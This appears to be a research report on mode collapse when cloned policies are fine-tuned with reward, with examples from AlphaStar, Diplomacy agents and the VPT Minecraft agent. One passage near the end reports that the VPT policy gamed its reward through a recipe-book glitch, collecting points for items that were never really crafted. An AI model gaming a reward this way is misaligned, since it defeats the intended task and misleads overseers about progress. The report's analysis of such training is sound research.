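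Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, removed chance from the analysis by letting the policy follow the exact gradient. For two outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the policy's average reward. Suppose two outcomes succeed with probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent and the policy otherwise fails. Both successes are 0.5 above the average, so the logarithm of their ratio grows at a rate of $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$. The more common success pulls ahead although it earns no more.

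Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their equation implies that it may be slow, because the pull weakens as failures disappear and the average reward approaches the reward for success. They also observed collapse on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, where GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for random behaviour. When they divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome, the policy covered all four.

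Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found the same tendency in a task with several steps. A small network had to write out a path between two points in a graph of 100 nodes. It first learned from ten random walks for each pair of points, then received a reward of 1 for every valid path. The researchers prove that once invalid steps have disappeared, the policy is expected to stay as far from an even spread over the valid steps or move further from it. In the experiment, the policy kept losing variety after reaching 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, until it produced only one path per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as it lost variety.

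### What the anchor preserves and what it costs

Wang and colleagues also worked out where anchored training can come to rest. For a given target and current position, let $q(k)$ be the trained policy's probability of moving to node $k$ and $q_0(k)$ the base policy's. At any stable point, each next step satisfies

$$q(k) = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad q(k) \propto q_0(k)\, e^{v(k)/\beta},$$

where $v(k)$ is the probability that the step belongs to a valid path, given how the policy now behaves. Equally useful steps keep the proportions they had in the base policy. In the experiment, policies trained with an anchor went on producing many different paths. Dang and colleagues prove a matching result for their slot machine: if anchored REINFORCE settles down, the good arms keep their original proportions.

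The anchor also limits accuracy, because it preserves the base policy's mistakes as well as its variety, and a valid step that was rare at the start can gain only so much. In the Minecraft example, the builders begin with a success rate of 1 per cent and reach 35.5 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$, although perfect play would reach 100. In the graph experiment, a stronger anchor likewise increased variety and lowered accuracy on the training pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier research reported conflicting results about anchors because an anchor helps when the base policy is capable but holds training back when it is weak.

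The zero in the stable-point formula means that a policy can settle without a way of acting that it has already lost. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, explains why the anchor may not restore it. Training estimates the anchor's penalty from the policy's own samples, so once a mode stops appearing in them, the penalty no longer counteracts its loss. Actual training can therefore fall short of the optimum given by the formula for an anchored policy.

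Some evidence suggests that the aim is achievable in simple cases. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained a policy to choose among 100 actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earned rewards. GRPO kept both groups at every positive anchor setting they tried. They also note that developers often leave out an explicit anchor. Training still begins at the base policy and usually stops long before convergence, so the policy may stay close to its starting point anyway. If so, a short training run without an anchor could preserve more variety than the collapse theorems suggest.

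An anchor can also interfere with training if the base policy's actions vary too little. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a cloned policy whose average movements achieved 60 per cent of the best possible return, keeping those averages fixed while reducing the spread around them. As the spread approached zero, even small departures from the averages produced very large penalties, and training became unstable. This is a particular risk for robots, because their movements vary continuously and their demonstrators may have been very consistent.

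### The disagreement over what counts as collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and draw a much less favourable conclusion. They compare the probabilities of two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\frac{P^*(y_1)}{P^*(y_2)} = \frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_2)}\; e^{(G(y_1) - G(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If two outputs have unequal rewards, a weak anchor greatly magnifies the effect of the difference. With a reward difference of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, a setting the paper describes as common, the probability of the better output relative to the other is multiplied by $e^{100}$, which is more than $10^{43}$. If the rewards are equal, the exponential equals 1, so a rare solution stays as rare relative to a common one as it was in the base policy. Neither lowering $\beta$ nor computing the divergence in the opposite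 order makes the rare solution relatively more likely in this case.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that an anchor prevents collapse. If the base policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too. Both results are correct. They differ because preventing collapse here only means keeping every action's probability above zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if all high-reward outputs are likely.

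A probability above zero is too weak a test of whether an action survives, since an action that the policy takes once in $10^{43}$ attempts has in practice disappeared. But the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues is too strict for judging what fine-tuning did to a cloned policy. If 99 per cent of demonstrators lift a cup by the handle and 1 per cent by the rim, an optimum with the same proportions has lost nothing. This report defines collapse as only one mode remaining although others would earn as much. By that definition, the anchored optimum doesn't cause collapse when rewards are equal, but it does preserve any imbalance that cloning left.

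Unequal expected rewards are a more serious concern for game-playing agents, and they arise even when every win earns the same reward. Suppose an air attack wins 52 per cent of games and a ground attack 50 per cent, and the result depends only on what a hidden opponent has built. The expected rewards differ by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.01$, the air attack's odds against the ground attack rise by a factor of 7.4. With $\beta = 0.001$, they rise by a factor of nearly 500 million, which effectively removes the ground attack even though it wins almost as often.

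GX-Chen and colleagues propose replacing the reward for every output above a chosen standard of quality with one that compensates for the output's rarity under the base policy. The anchored optimum then gives all of these outputs the same probability. This makes sense in a search for new molecules, where the rare answers may be the most valuable. It is less suitable for preserving the habits of a population of players, because the recordings also show how common each habit is.

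### Four ways in which behaviour changes

Different changes to the policy can reduce variety or raise reward during reward fine-tuning, and four of them are worth distinguishing.

**Choosing among demonstrators** changes their shares of the mixture. In the Minecraft example, if the shares moved to their values at $\beta = 0.25$ but each group played as before, overall success would rise from 5.1 to 13.1 per cent. Choosing alone can do no better than the best demonstrators, so the limit here is the 20 per cent that a policy would reach by imitating only miners.

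**Sharpening each demonstrator** makes successful episodes more common within each group. If the shares stayed at 50, 30 and 20 per cent while each group improved as in the table, overall success would reach 52 per cent, which accounts for most of the gain in the example. A sharpened builder still builds, but looks for diamonds more effectively along the way. A policy can therefore lose much of its randomness while keeping every demonstrator's style.

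**Joining behaviour from several demonstrators** produces an episode that no single one of them would have played. For example, a policy might find a cave like an explorer and then dig like a miner. A perfect clone rarely does this, because after enough exploring it is likely to keep acting like an explorer. Suppose the base policy joins behaviour this way in 3 episodes in 10,000 and succeeds in 90 per cent of those. These episodes account for only 0.5 per cent of its successes. If every diamond earns the same reward, they will still account for only 0.5 per cent of successes at the anchored optimum, however small $\beta$ becomes. Joining becomes common only if the combination earns more reward than the alternatives, or if training weakens or moves the anchor. Imperfect clones that switch between demonstrators give training more combinations to reinforce, so this defect in cloning may be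 useful.

In training of this kind, Wang and colleagues saw their policy discover correct paths that were missing from its original data, and they credit these discoveries for most of its advantage over further cloning. They also tested a block-stacking puzzle in which the demonstrations contained every legal move at least once, so any new solution had to be a new sequence of familiar moves.

**Finding behaviour that nobody showed** is harder. A neural network usually gives at least a tiny probability to every action, so the formula does not rule anything out completely. But by the ratio formula, a new behaviour that starts a billion times rarer than a known success needs a reward higher by $\beta \ln 10^9$, or about 20.7 times $\beta$, to become as likely. That is 5.2 points of reward at $\beta = 0.25$ and 0.21 points at $\beta = 0.01$. If a win is worth 1 and nothing is worth more, a new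 way of winning that is only as reliable as the old one cannot overtake it under a fixed anchor.

A one-in-a-billion sequence will also almost never appear by chance for training to reinforce. It can still emerge gradually if each change toward it earns more reward than the last, because each change makes the next more likely to appear. We can't tell from the optimum whether such a route exists. The optimum also leaves out forgetting, because it treats every trajectory as separate and ignores the fact that a network's skills share weights.

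### When narrowing has a cost

If all that matters is the reward from a single attempt, a policy loses nothing by dropping ways of acting that earn no more than the one it keeps. The loss appears when someone uses the policy for several attempts at the same problem. Dang and colleagues write the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds as

$$1 - (1 - \rho)^K,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of success on each attempt.

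Imagine two policies for solving puzzles. One varies its methods and has a 50 per cent chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt. The other always uses the same method, which works every time on 60 per cent of the puzzles and never on the rest. With one attempt per puzzle, the narrow policy does better, solving 60 per cent of the puzzles against an average of 50 per cent for the varied one. With ten attempts, the varied policy solves 99.9 per cent on average, while the narrow one still solves 60 per cent.

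DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a real example. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the moves of human players. They then copied that network and trained the copy to win games against earlier versions of itself. The reward-trained copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original when each network's moves were chosen directly from its own output.

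The full program used a network's probabilities to decide which moves to examine in a search through possible continuations, rather than to choose its move directly. Moves with higher probabilities got a larger bonus, so the program examined them sooner and more often. The cloned network worked better in this role than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If a strong move has almost no probability, the program may never examine it enough to discover its value.

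They presumed this was the reason but did not test it separately, so some other difference between the networks may have contributed. The reward-trained network was still useful for training AlphaGo's second kind of network, which estimated who would win from a given position. That network performed better when it learned from the reward-trained policy's games than from the cloned policy's.

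## AlphaStar: preserving human strategies while training to win

DeepMind's StarCraft team expected reinforcement learning to narrow the range of strategies that AlphaStar had copied from people, and they designed much of the training to prevent this. StarCraft II has no single best strategy. An army that beats one opponent loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, and players see only the enemy units that come within sight of their own. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October announcement of the finished system, describes how the narrowing would happen. Some strategies in a cloned policy are easier to improve than others, and ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on those. The neglected strategies look worse and worse by comparison, so the agent drops them, even though they might have worked with more practice. Practice speeds up this loss by improving the favoured strategy, whereas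 the good arms in Dang and colleagues' slot-machine problem always paid the same.

### Cloning with a description of the strategy

StarCraft players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate network for each race. For each player in the 971,000 recordings, they extracted a strategy statistic, $z$. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and summarises which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any point in the game. The network learned to predict each action from $z$ together with everything observed so far:

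$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z).$$

In 10 per cent of cases the researchers set $z$ to zero, so the same network learned to play both with and without a description of the strategy. When it has no description, it has to rely on its own earlier actions to stay with a plan, as any policy cloned from varied demonstrators does.

Because $z$ summarises a whole game, it reflects what the player learned about the opponent during it. For example, a player who saw enemy aircraft may have built anti-aircraft units, which then appear in $z$. If the network receives the same $z$ against a different opponent, following it means preparing for aircraft the network may never face, which can conflict with winning.

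The last stage of cloning used the 16,000 games won by top players. In games between Protoss players, it raised the win rate against the strongest built-in bot tested from 87 to 96 per cent. The cloned agents could still make every unit in the game, and Vinyals and colleagues describe their play as qualitatively diverse from one game to the next.

### The anchor and the sampled strategy

The agents then trained by playing one another for the win-or-loss reward. One part of the update moved the policy toward stretches of its own play that had gone better than expected. In a test against fixed opponents, adding it raised the average win rate from 73 to 82 per cent. Such an update can only strengthen a strategy the agent still uses, so the researchers needed ways to keep the agent using human strategies.

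One of these was a KL anchor to the cloned policy, which stayed in place throughout reinforcement learning. If the agent stopped building aircraft, it would incur a penalty in every situation where the cloned policy would often have built them. The anchor covers all behaviour, including how the agent moves its units and when it looks around the map, and nobody has to specify which strategies to keep.

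The other was $z$. In some games the main agents, which DeepMind meant to use in the end, received a $z$ drawn at random from the human recordings, along with pseudo-rewards for following it. One pseudo-reward depends on the edit distance between the build order in $z$ and the agent's own, which is the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If $z$ begins with a worker, a supply depot and a barracks, and the agent makes the worker, the barracks and then the depot, the distance is 2. Other pseudo-rewards depend on how many entries differ between the summaries of what the human and the agent made.

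Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25 per cent of the time. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a smaller reimplementation of AlphaStar at Tencent, used four types: build order, units, effects and upgrades. If AlphaStar had the same four and switched them on independently, about 32 per cent of the games with a $z$ gave no reward for following it. In those games, the anchor penalty was the only penalty for departing from the human plan.

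Sampling $z$ changes how reward affects the mixture of demonstrators. Under the reweighting formula, reward shifts probability from less successful demonstrators to more successful ones. Here the strategy comes from a randomly drawn recording, and the policy has no influence on the draw. If 3 per cent of the sampled recordings open with early aircraft, then 3 per cent of the training games with a $z$ specify that opening, however often the agent loses them. The agent can narrow its play in these games only by departing from $z$. In games without a $z$, the agent chooses its own strategy, and only the anchor holds it near human play.

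### The league

How often a strategy wins depends on its opponents. An agent that trains only against its current self can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and forget how to beat earlier ones. Vinyals and colleagues measured this forgetting by taking each agent's lowest win rate against any of its earlier versions, averaged over training. Plain self-play scored 46 per cent, while mixing self-play with games against past versions scored 71 per cent. The two methods produced agents of nearly equal strength.

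The full system extended this schedule to a league. From time to time a copy of each agent joined the league as a frozen player, which later agents could meet but which no longer learned. The chance that a main agent met a particular frozen player $B$ was proportional to

$$f(x_B) = (1 - x_B)^p,$$

where $x_B$ is the agent's probability of beating $B$ and $p$ is a positive number. With $p = 2$, three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time would receive about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of the games. A strategy that the agent can't handle therefore keeps coming back until it can.

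DeepMind trained twelve agents at once, in three roles.

| Role | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (one per race) | 35% current main agents, 50% frozen players, 15% players they have forgotten how to beat and strong past exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiters (one per race) | Current main agents, or a mix with earlier versions when those are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
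| League exploiters (two per race) | Frozen players from the whole league | After beating all players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

Resets let the league become more varied even when each exploiter's play narrows. An exploiter that has specialised in an early rush leaves a frozen copy in the league, then starts again from the full range of human play and may specialise in something else. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues analysed Protoss games and counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone, because newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

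Exploiters can also reduce the reward that the main agents get from narrow play. If an agent plays rock in 60 per cent of rounds and paper and scissors in 20 per cent each, its average reward against an exploiter that always plays paper is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. Choosing each option a third of the time would raise this to zero. An opponent that learns to exploit predictable play therefore gives the agent a reason to keep several options, which a fixed reward does not.

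In StarCraft, however, an agent can see what its opponent is building and respond, so it may need only one flexible plan to beat many different strategies. The league directly rewards beating a wide range of play, and an agent could do that with only a few openings of its own.

### How much each use of human data added

To find out which uses of human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the agent with some of those uses removed. The tests were simplified to one map, only Protoss against Protoss, only main agents, and an even split between self-play and games against past versions. Training lasted 10 billion steps, roughly a twentieth of what each agent processed in the full run. The table gives Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. These ratings are on a different scale from public ladder ratings.

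| Version | Elo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | – |
| Cloning only | 936 | +787 |
| Reinforcement learning from the cloned policy | 1,020 | +84 |
| The same, with the KL anchor | 1,400 | +380 |
| The same, with the anchor and $z$ | 1,540 | +140 |

Reinforcement learning that started from a cloned policy finished 871 points above reinforcement learning without human data, but only 84 points above the cloned policy itself. By the paper's rating formula, an 84-point lead means winning about 55 per cent of games. Adding the anchor, which keeps pulling the agent toward human play during training, gave another 380 points, enough to win about 72 per cent of games against the version without it. Most of the 604 points AlphaStar gained after cloning therefore came from the anchor (63 per cent), with another 23 per cent from $z$.

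This is good evidence that the anchor made AlphaStar stronger, but weaker evidence that it did so by preserving strategies. The ratings measure only wins, and an anchor might also help by stopping the agent from forgetting how to control its units. The researchers added $z$ only after the anchor, so we don't know how much $z$ would have achieved alone. Human data also shaped the test opponents. Some followed selected human strategies, and others came from the full league, where every agent began as a clone. An agent trained without human data may have done especially badly because it had never faced this kind of play.

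Another result from the simplified set-up fits DeepMind's explanation of narrowing. Removing the limit on how fast the agent could act lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent without the limit may learn more about fine control of its units and less about different strategies, though they did not test this directly.

The league made the agents stronger, beyond what the human data contributed. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The league also made the population as a whole harder to exploit, which fits its purpose of exposing weaknesses that self-play with a single agent would miss.

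### Ratings against people

DeepMind tested the agents on the public ladder under anonymous accounts, against players who had opted in to the experiment. The ladder's rating system is similar to Elo.

| Race | Cloned agent | After 44 days in the league | Final agent's wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 |

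The cloned agents ranked above 84 per cent of players on average. After 27 days in the league, they were in the top 0.5 per cent. The three final versions ranked above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 active players on the European server, and all reached Grandmaster, the ladder's highest division. The opponents did not know whom they were facing, so these ratings do not measure how well AlphaStar would play against someone who could study it and play it repeatedly.

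In all these games the agents played without a $z$, so the results come from the uninstructed policy, the part of AlphaStar's behaviour that $z$ protected least. Han and colleagues later counted the units in recordings of AlphaStar's games against people. Against other Zerg players, the only fighting or support units the Zerg agent made were Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. It made a few other types against Terran and Protoss.

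This looks like considerable narrowing, since the cloned agents could make every unit, but the final Zerg agent met other Zerg players in only six of its 30 games. It won five of them, its best result against any race, so there is no sign that the narrow choice of units made it lose games. Four unit types also leave room for different build orders and attack timings. The unit counts don't show that the agent had settled on one way of playing, or that other ways would have won as often, and we would need to know both to call this collapse.

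Diego Schwimer, a professional player who advised DeepMind, thought that AlphaStar's strategies and style were entirely its own and attributed this to the league. If he was right, the anchor still allowed play that was very unlikely under the policy trained on human recordings. His impression is compatible with the unit counts, because an agent can discover unusual strategies and still use a smaller range than the people it learned from.

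### Which part of the system is the agent

The name AlphaStar can refer to a single trained network, to a network with a particular $z$, or to the whole league of almost 900 frozen players. How varied AlphaStar's play seems depends on which of these played, since the same network may play quite differently with another $z$.

The first public matches fit this last sense best. In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar played five games against the professional Dario Wünsch and five against Grzegorz Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the matches in January, describes the "final agent" as a mixture of the league's players. This mixture, called the Nash distribution, is the weighting of players that is hardest for the rest of the league to exploit. DeepMind drew agents from it without replacement, so the matches used several networks. Some agents in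 that league also had their own objectives, such as winning while building more of a particular unit.

Komincz correctly remarked that he had faced different strategies in almost every game. This doesn't show that any single network varied its play, because changing the network between games could have produced all the variety, even if each network always played the same way.

In the later rated games, one network per race played all of that race's games at each stage of testing, without $z$ or help from the rest of the league. By then the Nash distribution put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests that older ones added little strength. The Grandmaster result is therefore most accurately attributed to three agents, one for each race. Exploiters had helped to train them, many of which were specialists that other players could easily beat.

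The network with a $z$ is harder to classify, because changing $z$ can change its strategy without changing its weights. Vinyals and colleagues used $z$ this way to build test opponents, training agents with $z$ fixed to one of 17 chosen strategies, such as an early rush with cannons. This fits either view of unity, since $z$ could direct one competent player or select among separate skills. The main agents also learned to win with whatever $z$ they received, so all their strategies had the same purpose, even where a pseudo-reward for imitation competed with it.

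The uninstructed agent can also vary its play in response to the opponent. Han and colleagues tested this in their agent, TStarBot-X, by setting $z$ to zero and playing it against specialist opponents. It answered aircraft called Mutalisks with large numbers of Hydralisks, which are good against them, and answered a rush of Zerglings and Banelings with the same units. Against itself, it tended to use Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers. Together, these games would look like the work of several demonstrators with different preferences, but a single policy produced them by adapting to each opponent in order to win. To measure how much of the human mix of strategies the agent retains, researchers would need to compare games against the same opponent.

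### Human conventions in Diplomacy

In StarCraft, playing unlike a human can be an advantage because the only other player is an opponent to surprise. In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, success depends on cooperating with some of the others, so a strategy that works against opponents may still hurt a player if potential allies don't recognise it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, studied the version without conversation, where players must infer each other's intentions from their moves. They found that training without an anchor to human play moved agents away from it, even when training started from a cloned policy. Such agents scored far lower against human-like opponents than an anchored agent that used the same search to choose its moves. The anchored agents, called Diplodocus,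 plan as though the other players follow human habits to varying degrees, but choose their own moves with a much weaker anchor. They use a stronger one on the first turn to make their openings more varied and more human. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the points, where equal players would get about 14 per cent each, and an agent trained without human data averaged 13 per cent. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that AlphaStar used its anchor mainly to help exploration and make learning more efficient, whereas theirs also kept the agent intelligible to its partners.

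### What later StarCraft research found

Attempts with less computing power since AlphaStar's 2019 results suggest that its methods do not guarantee varied strategies. Han and colleagues reimplemented them for Zerg against Zerg, with cloning, an anchor, $z$ and a league of one main agent and four exploiters. Their system generated training data at about one seventy-third of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. The researchers suspected too little exploration, and noted that playing only one race against itself left fewer chances to discover new strategies.

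Their main remedy was to divide the human data before reinforcement learning favored some strategies over others. They fine-tuned the cloned policy separately on six subsets of recordings, each containing a particular unit or strategy, and started exploiters from the resulting specialists. In week-long comparisons, this produced exploiters that used a much wider range of units and a stronger main agent.

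Han and colleagues also found that an anchor to a weak base policy holds training back, a problem Wang and colleagues later described. Their clone lost some games to players in the ladder's Platinum league, one below the Diamond league that AlphaStar's clone had reached. They therefore added a penalty, applied only in the first four minutes of each game, for departing from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier. The agent then improved noticeably faster. A moving anchor like this limits sudden change, but over time the agent can still drift far from human play. After 57 days the agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. One of these players praised the agents' diverse strategies, but some of that diversity came from the sampled $z$ that the researchers had given them in about half the games.

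On a smaller scale, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) compared three ways of regularising reinforcement learning for a Protoss agent that played against built-in bots. One version settled on an early rush. The other two played similarly, starting with many Gateways, which produce basic ground troops, and adding aircraft later. An agent has much less reason to keep several strategies against a handful of simple bots than against AlphaStar's league, so it is unclear how much of this narrowing the regularisation could have prevented.

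*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) removed the league and tested what agents could learn from recorded human games alone. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, the results of past games serve as rewards, but the agent cannot learn by playing new games. Agents trained this way won 90 per cent of their games against the earlier cloned AlphaStar. Agents could therefore learn much stronger play from the recordings than the original cloning had achieved, though some of the improvement may come from better networks and training methods rather than from the use of rewards.

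More recent work often addresses a different problem. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes a shift to language-model agents that play StarCraft II through a text interface and make high-level strategic decisions instead of controlling individual units. It criticises AlphaStar for requiring a prohibitive amount of computation and for its limited generalisation. These agents avoid much of that computation, but they don't face AlphaStar's difficulty of preserving thousands of precise human actions while learning which ones win.

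## Minecraft: from open-ended play to one task

The players that AlphaStar copied were all trying to win, whereas Minecraft has no winner and its players decide whether to build, explore, farm or fight. OpenAI's researchers rewarded VPT only for progress toward a diamond pickaxe, which is one of the many things people pursue in the game.

### What the base policy did unprompted

Baker and colleagues collected about 270,000 hours of video with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They kept the 70,000 hours that showed survival mode, in which players start with nothing, and that had no logos or webcam pictures over the game. The choice of videos therefore already favoured some kinds of play.

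To label the videos with actions, the researchers paid contractors to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse input. They then trained a labelling network on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The network infers each action from the frames before and after it, which is much easier than predicting a player's next move. If the inventory opens in the next frame, for example, the player has probably just pressed the inventory key. On recordings held back from training, the network identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy.

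The researchers made two changes to plain cloning. People do nothing in 35 per cent of frames, but early clones often did nothing in more than 95 per cent, so the researchers removed idle frames from the data. They also made VPT choose among whole combinations of keys, because choosing each key independently can mix demonstrators, just as choosing each robot joint's movement independently can. Suppose half of the players in some situation move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that independently presses each of the four keys with probability one half will match one of these two choices only one time in eight.

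In an hour of play, the base policy chopped down trees and sometimes turned the logs into planks and crafting tables, which players need to make most tools. It swam, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, made dyes from flowers, killed zombies, and took items from village chests. It also copied a trick called pillar jumping, in which a player climbs by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot.

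It was much worse at crafting. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, or about one every five hours, while the contractors made 5.44 an hour. Some of this gap may reflect different habits, since the contractors did not necessarily play like people who post videos. But a proficient player needs about 50 seconds to make a crafting table, so the policy was clearly poor at carrying out the steps in sequence.

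### A reward for each step toward the pickaxe

For reward fine-tuning, the researchers used a smaller version of the policy, with 248 million weights instead of 500 million. Each episode lasted ten minutes and began in a new world. The researchers worked backward from a diamond pickaxe to list what a player would need, then added coal, torches and a few spare logs. The policy earned points for each item up to a fixed quantity, with no limit for diamonds and diamond pickaxes.

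| Stage | Items and quantities rewarded | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestones, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamond | 3 diamonds and the first diamond pickaxe | 16 |

Items needed in bulk earn less reward each. A log is worth one eighth of a point and a crafting table is worth a whole point, which discourages the policy from collecting more wood when it could make a table.

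Even so, the most direct way to earn one reward can make the next one harder to get. Once the policy has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down, but that leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe. A player who thinks ahead picks up the table first, which takes a few seconds. A policy that has copied such players has some tendency to do the same before it is trained with any reward.

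VPT adds its KL anchor to the training loss in this form:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \rho_k\, D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad \rho_k = 0.2 \times 0.9995^k,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the cloned policy, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training and $k$ the number of training iterations so far. With the cloned policy first, the divergence becomes very large if the new policy almost stops doing something that the clone often did in the same situation. The anchor also replaces the usual bonus for random behaviour. When the policy has no reason to prefer one action over another, it falls back on what people tend to do, which is much more likely to lead somewhere than pressing keys at random.

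Baker and colleagues found that a strong anchor kept the policy from optimizing the reward, while a weak one did not preserve its skills. They therefore started with a strong anchor and gradually weakened it, lowering its coefficient from 0.2 to 0.027 over about 4,000 iterations. The reweighting formula describes this training only loosely, because it assumes a constant coefficient and a divergence with its arguments in the opposite order.

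The paper gives the length of training as 1.3 million episodes in one place and 1.4 million in another. At ten minutes per episode, either figure comes to about 25 years of continuous play.

### Four training runs

The researchers compared four runs, which differed in their starting policy and in whether they used an anchor. The early-game clone in the table is the base policy after further cloning on videos of players starting a new world.

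| Starting policy | KL anchor | Average reward | What the policy learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Base policy | Yes | Near 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game clone | Yes | 25 | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Early-game clone | No | Stalled after 100,000 episodes | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

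When contractors had the same objective, 57 per cent obtained an iron pickaxe within ten minutes, 15 per cent obtained diamonds and 12 per cent a diamond pickaxe. The best policy beat them at iron pickaxes and roughly matched them at diamonds, but made diamond pickaxes far less often. Four out of five contractors who found diamonds in time also made the pickaxe, while the policy did so in about one in eight of the episodes in which it found diamonds. The paper does not explain this difference. The policy may have found its diamonds too late in the episode or found fewer than the three it needed.

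Baker and colleagues report that during fine-tuning the successful policy also learned to mine in efficient patterns, explore caves, return to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and burn old wooden pickaxes as fuel. They don't say how many of these skills already appeared in the videos, so we can't tell which ones the reward only made more common.

There are two explanations for why the run from the base policy stopped before iron ingots. Baker and colleagues thought the base policy was too unlikely to smelt iron, even with all the materials in hand, for the reward to reinforce it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results that shares an author with the VPT paper, reports instead that the policy found a glitch in the recipe book. If it clicked on an item and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared without being crafted.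 The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. According to this account, the policy collected points for a fake crafting table and so never had a real one to make a wooden pickaxe with. The early-game clone, which had stronger habits of proper crafting, avoided this problem.

The glitch is hard to reconcile with the published results. Players can't craft iron ore and have to mine it with a stone pickaxe or better, so a policy that learned to mine it must have made working tools. The glitch may have affected only part of the training, or an earlier run. Baker and colleagues' explanation fits the published results better, but they did not test it separately.

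### Skills that do not pay and skills that have not paid yet

Reward fine-tuning could narrow VPT's behaviour for two reasons. One is that the reward favours a single route. Picking flowers and building a house earn no reward, and in a ten-minute episode they take up time the policy could use to find iron. Even collecting a useful item earns no more reward once the policy reaches the limit for that item. Dropping these activities is a correct response to the reward rather than collapse, because they would not have earned as much.

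Fine-tuning probably narrowed the policy's range of behavior, but Baker and colleagues did not measure this. They counted the items on the way to the pickaxe but did not report how often the fine-tuned policy still hunted, swam or visited villages. Some of those habits may have survived because they interfered little with the task or helped the policy stay alive.

The other reason is forgetting. Without an anchor, the policy learned to obtain only the four items that the early-game clone could already get, worth at most 4 points in total. Dropping flowers could not have caused this, since a policy that concentrated on the reward would have gone on to make a wooden pickaxe. Baker and colleagues suggest that, while the policy was practising chopping trees and making planks, training overwrote what it had learned from people about the later steps, before it could be rewarded for them.

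Their evidence for this is suggestive but weak. Each result comes from a single training run, and the unanchored run also used a learning rate about one seventh that of the other runs. The researchers chose this rate as the best of five they tried. At the other runs' rate, the unanchored policy did not even learn to collect logs. They suspect that an anchor also prevents any single update from changing the policy too much, which would help even if nothing were forgotten. A more direct test would give the unanchored policy planks, sticks and a crafting table and check whether it could still make a pickaxe.

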